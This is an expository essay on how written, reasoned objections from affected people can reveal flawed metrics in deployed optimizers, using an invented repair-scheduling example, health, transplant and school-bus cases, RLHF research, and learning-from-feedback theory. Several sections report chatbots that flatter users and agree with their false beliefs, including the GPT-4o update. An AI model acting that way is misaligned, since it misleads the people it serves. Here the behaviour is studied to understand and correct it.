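# Reasoned objections from affected people as a way to correct deployed AI systems

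## Metrics, ratings and reasoned objections

A reasoned objection is a complaint that states why an outcome is wrong, in terms that other people can check or argue about. "The last bus now leaves ten minutes before the hospital's late shift ends" is a reasoned objection because anyone with the timetable and the shift plan can check it, and people can then disagree about how much it matters. "The new timetable is useless" is only a complaint because it gives no reason. Councils, hospitals and companies have long received reasoned objections, but the objections have a new use now that many of these bodies leave decisions to software that optimizes a metric. The metric can be a poor measure of what people need, and the software cannot detect this from the metric itself. Operators usually ask for ratings instead. Whether written reasons can reveal an error that ratings miss depends partly on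 what the reasons contain and partly on what happens to them once they are submitted.

### Systems that pursue a number

A deployed optimizer is a system in use that chooses its actions to raise or lower a measured quantity, called its metric. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, observed that virtually every AI algorithm works this way. A program cannot rank ten thousand bus schedules without a rule that turns each one into a number. What people want from a bus service is not a number, so the operator chooses a measurable substitute, such as cost per pupil or minutes late.

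A metric can be a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure for years without causing an obvious failure. US health systems use a commercial algorithm to identify patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, showed that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care held down spending on them. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

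The general problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant had identified. The metric may track the goal imperfectly, so that the top-scoring option owes part of its score to luck. Strong optimization may push a system into conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. The metric may be a symptom of the goal and not a cause of it, in which case raising it achieves nothing. Finally, people may game the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends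 on how common very large gaps between metric and goal are. In the weak case over-optimizing is merely useless, and in the strong case it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the metric plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ. In the strong case, the average of G among outcomes where M exceeds a threshold falls as the threshold rises. The paper also allows for metrics that stay informative however strongly they are optimized.

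The harmful case often arises because the metric omits something that matters to people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has limited resources and several attributes people value, only some of which the metric covers. Its example is a content feed whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The metric includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

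Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The total is 16, and the metric, which counts only revenue and engagement, is 2. As the program shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four reach 5. The total is now 20, the best possible, and the metric is 10. Because the metric can still rise, the program continues until diversity and well-being are at zero. The metric and the total are then both about 14.1, so the total is lower than at the start. Somebody watching only the metric would have seen it rise throughout and had no reason to stop when the total was 20.

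Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one factor the metric omits can fall far enough. Then optimizing any fixed, incomplete metric indefinitely drives people's welfare below any given level. Real schedulers do not optimize indefinitely, and many probably stop while they are still doing good, so the theorem is a better guide to where continued optimization leads than to the state of any particular system.

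### The repair example

In an invented example, a city uses a program to schedule 1,000 repairs a month, of which 900 are ordinary jobs and 100 are broken wheelchair ramps. The program minimizes the average number of days to completion. Two plans are available.

| | 900 ordinary repairs | 100 wheelchair ramps | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 days each | 30 days each | 4.8 days |
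| Plan B | 5 days each | 10 days each | 5.5 days |

The program picks Plan A. A resident then writes to the city that while the ramp is broken she cannot leave home.

Nothing has malfunctioned. Compared with Plan B, Plan A saves three days on each of 900 jobs (2,700 days) and adds twenty days on each of 100 ramps (2,000 days), so the total wait is 700 days shorter. But the average gives a day without a ramp the same weight as a day with a dark street lamp, so it leaves out how waiting affects the person who waits.

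It takes surprisingly little to reverse the choice. Let one day without a ramp count as much as *w* ordinary days. Plan A then costs 1,800 + 3,000*w* and Plan B costs 4,500 + 1,000*w*, and Plan B comes out ahead as soon as *w* is greater than 1.35. The city does not have to believe that being shut indoors is ten times worse than walking past an unlit lamp. It only has to believe that it is more than 35 percent worse. (Whether weights of this sort are the right way to count the claims of a hundred people against those of nine hundred is a separate dispute.)

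### Three things the resident could have sent

She could have given the repair service one star. This is a scalar rating, a judgment expressed as a single number, such as a star count, or as one of two signs, such as a thumbs-down. Ratings take almost no effort to give, and a program can average them or train on them directly. But one star would not show whether she objected to a thirty-day wait, a rude crew or drilling at six in the morning.

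She could have written a complaint such as "this is a disgrace, sort it out". A clerk reading it would know that something was wrong and roughly how angry she was, but would learn little more about the cause than from the star rating.

She wrote that she cannot get out while the ramp is broken, a factual claim that an official could confirm by visiting. She also implied a value judgment, that being unable to get out is worse than most of what the other 900 people are putting up with. A visit can't settle that, but people can argue about it, which they couldn't have done if she had only left a star rating.

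In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) identifies a likely contributor as a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Before release, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days. It later concluded that the testers had noticed something its metrics missed, but their complaint was too vague to weigh easily against a favourable test. If a tester had written that the model agreed with whatever the user had just asserted, OpenAI could have tried to reproduce the behaviour and count how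 often it occurred, though it might still have launched the update.

NHSBT, the public body that runs the British system for allocating donated livers, ranks most adult patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is estimated survival over five years with a particular donor's liver minus estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission on behalf of liver patients, makes a reasoned objection that the five-year cap underestimates the benefit to younger people. Anyone can check this reasoning against the score's definition. If two patients would both die within weeks without a transplant, but one would live for six years with it and the other for forty, the score can credit each of them with five years at most.

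People can still disagree about much else, including how far ahead anyone can predict survival. A flaw in the score also doesn't prove that patients would be better off without it. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an article critical of the algorithm, reports that follow-up studies found it saves more lives than the system it replaced. The objection is a reason to lengthen the cap, which is a much smaller change than scrapping the score.

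### Changing the behaviour or changing the metric

A correction signal is information that leads the operator or the system to change its behaviour or its metric. Suppose a second resident writes to the city that its website says a crew mended her ramp on the fourth of the month, but the ramp is still broken. This is also a reasoned objection, and it is easy to act on. The city corrects the record and sends a crew. The program's goal is still average days to completion, but it now uses better data.

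The woman who cannot leave home has a different grievance, because the program did well by its metric when it left her waiting. The city may still treat her message like the other one by apologizing, sending a crew and closing the case, but then another hundred ramps will wait thirty days next month. To correct the error she found, the city has to change what the program minimizes, for instance by giving more weight to the days a ramp waits or by limiting how long any ramp may wait.

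Organizational theory has for decades called these two responses single-loop and double-loop learning. Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, compared them to two thermostats. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees is an example of single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require one that could ask why it was set to 68 and explore whether another temperature would work better. Argyris thought that successful professionals were good at the first and often bad at the second, because they had so rarely failed that they screened out criticism. A manager whose repair times have been falling for a year is in much the same position, since the falling times are evidence that things are going well.

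Operators sometimes change the metric. For the health algorithm, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the remedy as a switch from predicting expenditure to predicting a more direct measure of medical need. Around the start of 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed team's goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed a panel of users to learn which interactions they found meaningful. But Stray points out that it did not consult users on the choice of metric or publish any evaluation of whether anyone's well-being improved.

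Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason why revising a metric should help. In a second version of their model, a human replaces the metric at regular intervals. Each round then brings an improvement as long as the new metric covers the attributes that people currently care most about, relative to the resources those attributes require. The optimizer must also waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. The first condition is hard to meet in practice, because the human in the model knows what people care most about and a city official does not. The official may never have thought about ramps until somebody wrote in.

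In Boston, parents' reasoned objections led the public schools to drop an algorithm's plan rather than correct it. In 2017 the district adopted new start times from researchers at MIT, whose program balanced cost, teenagers' sleep, getting young children home before dark, and equity between racial groups. The plan changed the start times of 84 percent of schools and moved some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents objected that siblings would be on as many as three bus schedules, families would have to pay for more after-school care, and teenagers would finish too late for their jobs. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman notes that the team could have run the program again with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools, though the schedule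 would have been less equitable. By dropping the plan, the district gave up as much as $15 million in savings and a schedule under which about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m.

### People whom nobody asks

Affected people are those whose lives an optimizer's decisions change, whether or not they use it. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise notes in *Appendix A* of its guidance on AI risk that affected individuals "do not necessarily interact with" the system. Requests for ratings, however, mostly go to users. If the city asks only the person who reported a faulty ramp to rate the repair, a neighbour who depends on the same ramp gets no chance to rate it.

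A metric can leave out whole groups in this way. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of routing apps such as Waze, which when heavily used can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who have never opened the app. Airbnb can treat every guest fairly and still change a neighbourhood's rents and make-up. The paper's formal model has a provider who wants to maximize social benefit but works from an incomplete description of it, which may leave out non-users entirely. For small errors in that description, and for a certain class of utility functions, the resulting loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Slight errors would then cause little loss, but the loss would rise quickly as the errors grew.

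Some affected people do not know there is anything to object to. AI Snake Oil describes Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that the Transplant Benefit Score existed and would determine whether she got a liver. She then struggled to learn how it worked, and her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it.

The people who speak up are also not a representative sample of the rest. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito says he sided with the protesting parents until the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of them. Nearly all were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 percent. He thought families who liked the new schedule had probably paid less attention. But according to The Regulatory Review, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and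 a civil rights lawyers' group also came to oppose the plan, because lower-income households had less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. So the disruption the parents in the photograph complained of would probably have been worse for families who were not there.

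## What ratings can and cannot show about a wrong metric

Suppose the city stops waiting for letters and asks everyone who depends on a repair to rate the service from one to five stars, and everyone answers honestly. The ratings include everyone, unlike the photograph in Boston, which missed many families. If they still fail to reveal a fault in the metric, the reason must be a limitation of the ratings themselves.

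### A mean that agrees with the metric

| | 900 people with ordinary repairs | 100 ramp users | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.20 |
| Plan B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.13 |

Plan A wins again. A manager who distrusted the average wait and checked it against public opinion would come away reassured.

The two measures agree because, with these numbers, each day of waiting lowers everyone's rating by a tenth of a star. Switching from Plan A to Plan B makes ordinary residents wait three days longer and lowers their ratings by 0.3 stars, while ramp users wait twenty days less and give 2 stars more. The mean rating is therefore just the average wait in other units (Plan A is 0.7 days faster and 0.07 stars better). Even a woman who cannot leave home takes away only a tenth of a star per day, because the scale lets her take away four stars at most. If she took away three-tenths of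 a star per day, she would have to take away nine stars for a thirty-day wait.

Ratings do not always agree with a wrong metric. If the ramp users had given 1 star under Plan A and 5 under Plan B, the mean ratings would have been 4.15 for Plan A and 4.28 for Plan B, the opposite of the metric's ranking. Whether the ratings agree with the metric depends on how people translate their feelings into stars, and the city cannot work that out from the ratings.

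Even a low rating would leave the city unsure what to fix, because ramp users' 1.5, like one resident's single star, could reflect slow work, rudeness or bad repairs. This problem is separate from how fast a program can learn from ratings, because no number of ratings would identify the cause, and ten thousand more would only make the 1.5 figure more precise.

The resident's letter picks out one explanation, and the city can now add days confined at home to its metric. Under Plan A, 100 people spend 30 days each indoors, which comes to 3 days per request over all 1,000 requests. Under Plan B it comes to 1. Let *w* now be the penalty for each such day, on top of its ordinary place in the average wait. Plan A then scores 4.8 + 3*w* and Plan B scores 5.5 + *w*, where lower is better, and Plan B wins once *w* exceeds 0.35. (This is the same break-even point as the earlier 1.35, which included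 the ordinary day.)

The letter does not give a value for *w*. An official who thinks that confinement makes a day's wait only a fifth worse can accept everything in the letter and still keep Plan A, because the comparison still favors it, 5.4 to 5.7.

### What becomes of an omitted factor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the program in their model settles in a final state, every attribute that the metric omits has fallen to its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the program could lower it a little, use the freed resources on something the metric does cover, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. Plan A eventually mends the ramps because the average wait includes them. A metric that counted only street lamps and potholes could leave the ramps broken permanently.

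Ratings could catch a decline of this kind. In the content-feed example, users who rated the feed as a whole would presumably rate it lower once it got worse, and the operator would have a reason to stop even though the metric was still rising. But the ratings would give the operator no reason to add diversity and community well-being to the metric in particular.

The operator would need to know which attributes currently matter most to meet the condition under which revising a metric reliably helps, and cannot learn this from one overall number per person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a program that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in a suitable metric is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

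Even when someone has named the right factor, the operator can add it to the metric in the wrong form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward each time it reaches its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the metric also pays a twentieth of that reward for being at a halfway point, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. Similarly, a city that gave its program a small bonus for every inspection of a broken ramp might get many inspections but few repairs.

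### Comparisons and hidden context

Chatbot developers often use comparisons instead of star ratings. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and a program called a reward model learns from these choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people pick. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

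*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data. In its example, a chatbot advises American high school students on college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The data do not include anyone's income, so the reward model learns that people dislike this information, and the chatbot offers less of it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

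The standard method assumes that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where *u* is a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways the data omit, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers. It depends on how many people prefer the answer to each of the others, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

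In the repair example, 90 percent of residents would choose Plan A over Plan B, even if the ramps waited three hundred days. The researchers also proved that no method can recover average welfare from comparisons in every case. For example, in each of two cities, the 900 ordinary residents might gain 3 units of welfare apiece from Plan A. If each of the 100 ramp users in the first city loses 20 units, Plan A is better by 700 in total. If each loses 50 in the second city, Plan A is worse by 2,300. Residents of both cities would still favor Plan A by 90 percent to 10, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both cities and be wrong about one of them.

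In theory, numerical ratings do better here. If people report their welfare as a number and a program fits those numbers by least squares, it recovers the true average, so the chatbot keeps mentioning the Pell Grant. But a five-star scale is a poor way to report welfare if the worst month of someone's year can lower the service's rating by only four stars.

Comparisons are fine when the hidden differences are noise of the same kind on every option, such as raters' passing moods. A method that plays down intensity also has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

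Ratings and comparisons often disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for the same chatbot answers, and the two conflicted in 58 percent of the pairs that people judged. The figure is high partly because it counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a conflict. But people also seemed to apply different standards in the two formats. They could rate the denser answer higher and then choose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side.

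The feedback format also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick a chatbot's best answers, training one on ratings and another on comparisons. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained version led the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained version led it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the comparison-trained version led by 4 points and the rating-trained version by 5. An operator who checks a system with the same kind of feedback that shaped it is therefore liable to get a flattering result.

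### Splitting the ratings

A defender of ratings could fairly answer that a careful city would look beyond the mean. The database already records the type of repair, so one query would show an average rating of 1.5 from ramp users and 4.5 from everyone else. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in the American health algorithm in a similar way, without needing a letter from a patient, by comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

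The city could also ask for separate ratings of speed, courtesy and workmanship. If ramp users gave 1 for speed and 5 for the other two, the city could rule out rude crews and bad concrete as the problem. Or it could run Plan A in half its districts and Plan B in the rest, and see whether ramp users' ratings rise as their waits fall.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, shows that separate questions can reveal harm that quality ratings miss. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated a sycophantic model's responses to an interpersonal conflict as better than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28 percent when the chat was hypothetical and 10 percent when it was live. An operator with only the quality ratings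 would have chosen the sycophantic model. The researchers found the harm because they also asked participants about their willingness to repair the conflict.

In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. Of these, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best, while those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A count of choices alone would not have shown that difference.

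Ratings can show signs of differences between groups even when nobody has recorded the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested the models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them. In one version, the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half alone, and 77 percent on the harmlessness half. On the combined data the figure fell to 53 percent, a sign that something unrecorded was affecting the judgments. The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of each range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, their best version preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a standard model.

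This strong reply shows that ratings can sometimes expose an omitted factor. But a wide range of scores shows only that people disagree, not why, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves recommend that designers examine the answers that received such scores. Developers could also have trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only if someone had recorded which of the two each rater was judging.

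The city's database has the same limitation. Suppose a man with night blindness cannot go out after dark because the only lamp on his street is broken. His request is one of the 900 ordinary repairs, and his one-star rating barely changes the mean of 4.5. If the city responds to the split ratings by favouring ramps, as Plan B does, his lamp takes five days to repair instead of two. The reason in the woman's letter also applies to him, although the database shows nothing they have in common. If the city responds to her letter by counting days confined at home, it can count his evenings too, provided that the request form asks about them.

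The experiment across districts would establish that the wait is what bothers ramp users. But it would also show both groups' ratings falling by a tenth of a star for each day of waiting, and an analyst might reasonably conclude that a day without a ramp matters no more than a day without a street lamp. A city that doesn't run the experiment won't get this evidence from its ordinary ratings, because as long as the program always picks Plan A, the ramps always wait thirty days.

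Ratings of a single attribute can also be ambiguous. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an average respect rating of 3.66 to an AI with an objective manner and 4.47 to a strongly sycophantic one. A developer who saw only these ratings might try to make the objective AI more polite, even though its lower rating may partly reflect that it had told people things they didn't want to hear.

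So split ratings work well for factors that somebody has already recorded, and written reasons are most useful for the others. Once the city has the woman's letter, it can add a question about confinement to its ratings and learn how many people share her problem.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had both ratings and expert opinion when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. It had trained the model on several signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that adding them, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

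Users' favourable reaction before the launch came from an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the kind of feedback that had shaped it. Its other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those required before a launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it.

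The expert testers who doubted the model worked inside OpenAI and were not affected users. According to OpenAI, some were concerned about the model's tone and style, but they gave no detailed reason and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports a rather different account from employees. It says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a complaint specific enough to check and let the favourable numbers outweigh it. The vagueness of the testers' remarks would then explain less of what happened than OpenAI's account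 suggests.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This is closer to a reasoned objection than a thumbs-down is, because anyone could ask the model a similar question and see its answer. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The previous version was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the one OpenAI had just restored.

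The A/B test's average result may have been accurate. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the average hid failures in a minority of conversations, as the mean star rating hid the problem with the ramps. Splitting the results by topic might have revealed those failures. But OpenAI says that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that the company had not made such use a primary focus.

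Altman and other leaders had already received a warning in March, when people emailed them to praise ChatGPT, saying that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. These people would presumably have clicked thumbs-up, but their messages were strange enough that Altman asked colleagues to look into them.

### After somebody names the factor

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' preference for agreement leads a model to agree with users more often. When a user states a false belief in a question, the model can either agree with it or correct it. If agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, light training makes agreement more common. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to do so. The shift is small if the model almost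 always corrected such beliefs before training, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more frequent on those questions and rarer on the rest.

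The bias may be worst when the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results from this arrangement, and Shapira and colleagues offer a similar conjecture. ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down are rating answers to their own questions. If the conjecture is right, ratings from the people a system serves will reflect their wish to be agreed with as well as their knowledge of what went wrong, even before a model learns to manipulate them.

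Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. As with adding days confined at home to the repair metric, somebody must first name the factor and then find a way to detect it. They can calculate the penalty's weight because they decide in advance that training should leave the model no more sycophantic than it was before. The city has no such baseline for calculating *w*. Detection is easier for the city, since an official can visit a ramp and see whether it is broken, whereas agreement in a chatbot's answer may be only implied. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

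## How much information a stated reason adds

Once somebody names an omitted factor, the operator no longer has to search for it. How much searching this saves depends on what the person wrote. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure it. The theory concerns an AI agent that receives comments instead of a score. A city that schedules repairs and receives letters is in a similar position.

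### An agent that never sees its reward

In each round the agent picks an action from a finite list. The action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees the reward and only reads a text about what it did. Its regret is the total reward it missed by not choosing the best action every time. For the city, an action is a repair schedule, the reward is how well the schedule serves residents, and the texts are letters. The average wait is not the reward, because it may be the wrong measure of how well residents are served.

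The agent starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a description, in words or code, complete enough to determine every action's reward and the comments the action would attract. One of the city's hypotheses might be that every day of waiting counts the same, and another that a day confined at home counts 1.5 times as much as other days of waiting.

A verifier then compares each hypothesis with each comment. It returns a loss of 0 if the two are consistent and a loss of up to 1 if they are not. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent guesses heads. The comment "miss" rules out none of them, because tails is possible under all three. If the comment adds that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier can penalise the 0.5 hypothesis. Later comments may still contradict a hypothesis that survives.

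### A lock with five dials

Xu and colleagues' main example is a hidden chain of *L* reasoning steps, with *S* options at each step and a reward only if every step is right. It works like a combination lock. If the lock has five dials of ten digits each, someone who learns only whether it has opened may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If a helper names the first wrong dial after each attempt, they can settle one dial at a time, trying at most ten digits on each. If the helper also gives the correct digit, five corrections are enough.

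| Feedback on an attempt | Order of complexity | With S = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correction of that step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | constant |

Most of the saving comes from identifying which step is wrong. This is encouraging for complaints, because people can often say what is wrong without knowing how to fix it. The resident who cannot leave home has identified the faulty step. If she had added that no ramp should wait more than ten days, she would also have proposed a correction.

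But the lock example understates how useful ratings can be, because its reward is all or nothing. If the lock displayed the number of correct dials, a searcher could turn one dial at a time, watch the count and open it in about 50 attempts without any verbal feedback. Real ratings usually fall between these two cases, because they can rise as a service improves but, like the resident's single star, do not show which fault lowered them.

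In an experiment with real language models, the valuable step was instead listing the allowed alternatives. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models play 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per attempt. When a program rejected a move, it could report the location of the fault, the value found there, and the allowed alternatives. Compared with raw error messages, all three together raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other, while the location and value alone barely helped. The limit of four calls may explain this, since a person with four attempts at the lock gains little from a hint that still leaves 50 combinations. A city that revises its schedule once a year also has few attempts, so it should probably ask complainants what they would accept instead. They can answer in ordinary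 prose, which worked about as well in the experiment as a structured record.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues defined the transfer eluder dimension to compare kinds of feedback outside this example. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which, for each action, there are two hypotheses that fit the comments on all the earlier actions but disagree about the reward of that action. The dimension is small when a few comments are enough to settle the rewards.

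The woman's letter, for example, does not settle them. It contradicts the hypothesis that confinement makes a day's wait no worse, but it is consistent with a penalty *w* of either 0.2 or 0.5, and the best plan depends on which value is correct.

For the formal definition, let r(a, η) be the reward of action *a* under hypothesis η, let ℓ(a, o, η) be the verifier's loss for comment *o*, and let ε be a tolerance. Action *a* is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

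Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓmin(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r(a, η) − r(a, η′)| ≤ ε.

E averages over the comments people would write if η′ were true, and ℓmin(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss any hypothesis could achieve on those comments. If some pair meets the first condition and fails the second, *a* is ε-transfer independent. The ε-transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of the ones before it.

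The name comes from the eluder dimension, an older measure for agents that do see their rewards. Xu and colleagues proved that, by these measures, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments separate hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would, up to a constant. Letters can fail this condition, since a letter about ramps does not separate two hypotheses that differ only about street lamps, while a rating of the whole service might. It is therefore safer for an operator to ask for both a rating and a reason than to replace ratings with reasons.

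The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If a comment reveals the best action but nothing about how good the others are, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent only has to take that action.

### What HELiX guarantees

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses and, after each comment, drops those whose average loss exceeds the lowest one by more than a tolerance. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis with the highest possible reward and tries the action that is best under that hypothesis. Similarly, the city could adopt Plan B once it had ruled out every value of *w* up to 0.35, even without knowing *w* exactly.

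Over *T* rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the transfer eluder dimension, and *N* is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Because regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The agent ends up doing almost as well as if it had known the answer from the start, without ever seeing a reward. Progress can be slow, as halving the average loss takes sixteen times as many rounds. (It takes only four times as many for some better-behaved verifiers.)

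The bound is more useful for comparing kinds of feedback than for predicting how long learning will take. Average regret cannot exceed 1, so if only *T* and *d* mattered, the bound would be uninformative until *T* exceeded *d*². That would take 10 billion rounds when *d* is 100,000 and 2,500 rounds when *d* is 50. A city with a new schedule every month would need more than two centuries to reach 2,500 rounds. But a searcher who hears which dial is wrong opens the lock in about 50 attempts.

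Xu and colleagues also tested a practical version on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model proposed several hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. It did better than when it proposed one hypothesis and acted on it, but it wrote about four times as much text. In ten Battleship games that the researchers checked by hand, the true hypothesis was among the candidates at about 96 percent of steps. But the guarantee depends on conditions like those in Battleship, where the program always reports hits and misses correctly and the rules limit where a ship can be. Complaints often fail to meet such conditions.

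### A cause that is not on the list

HELiX can find the true hypothesis only if it is in the set at the start. Suppose the city's database has no entry for confinement, so the city considers only hypotheses about types of job, such as "ramps should count double." The hypothesis that best fits the woman's letter is then that ramps matter more. The city switches to Plan B, which helps her but makes the man with night blindness wait longer for his street lamp. The procedure gives the city no indication that it has chosen the wrong hypothesis.

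Robots make the same mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's hypotheses do not include distance from the table, it will attribute the push to something else. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with one another and does not check whether any of them is right.

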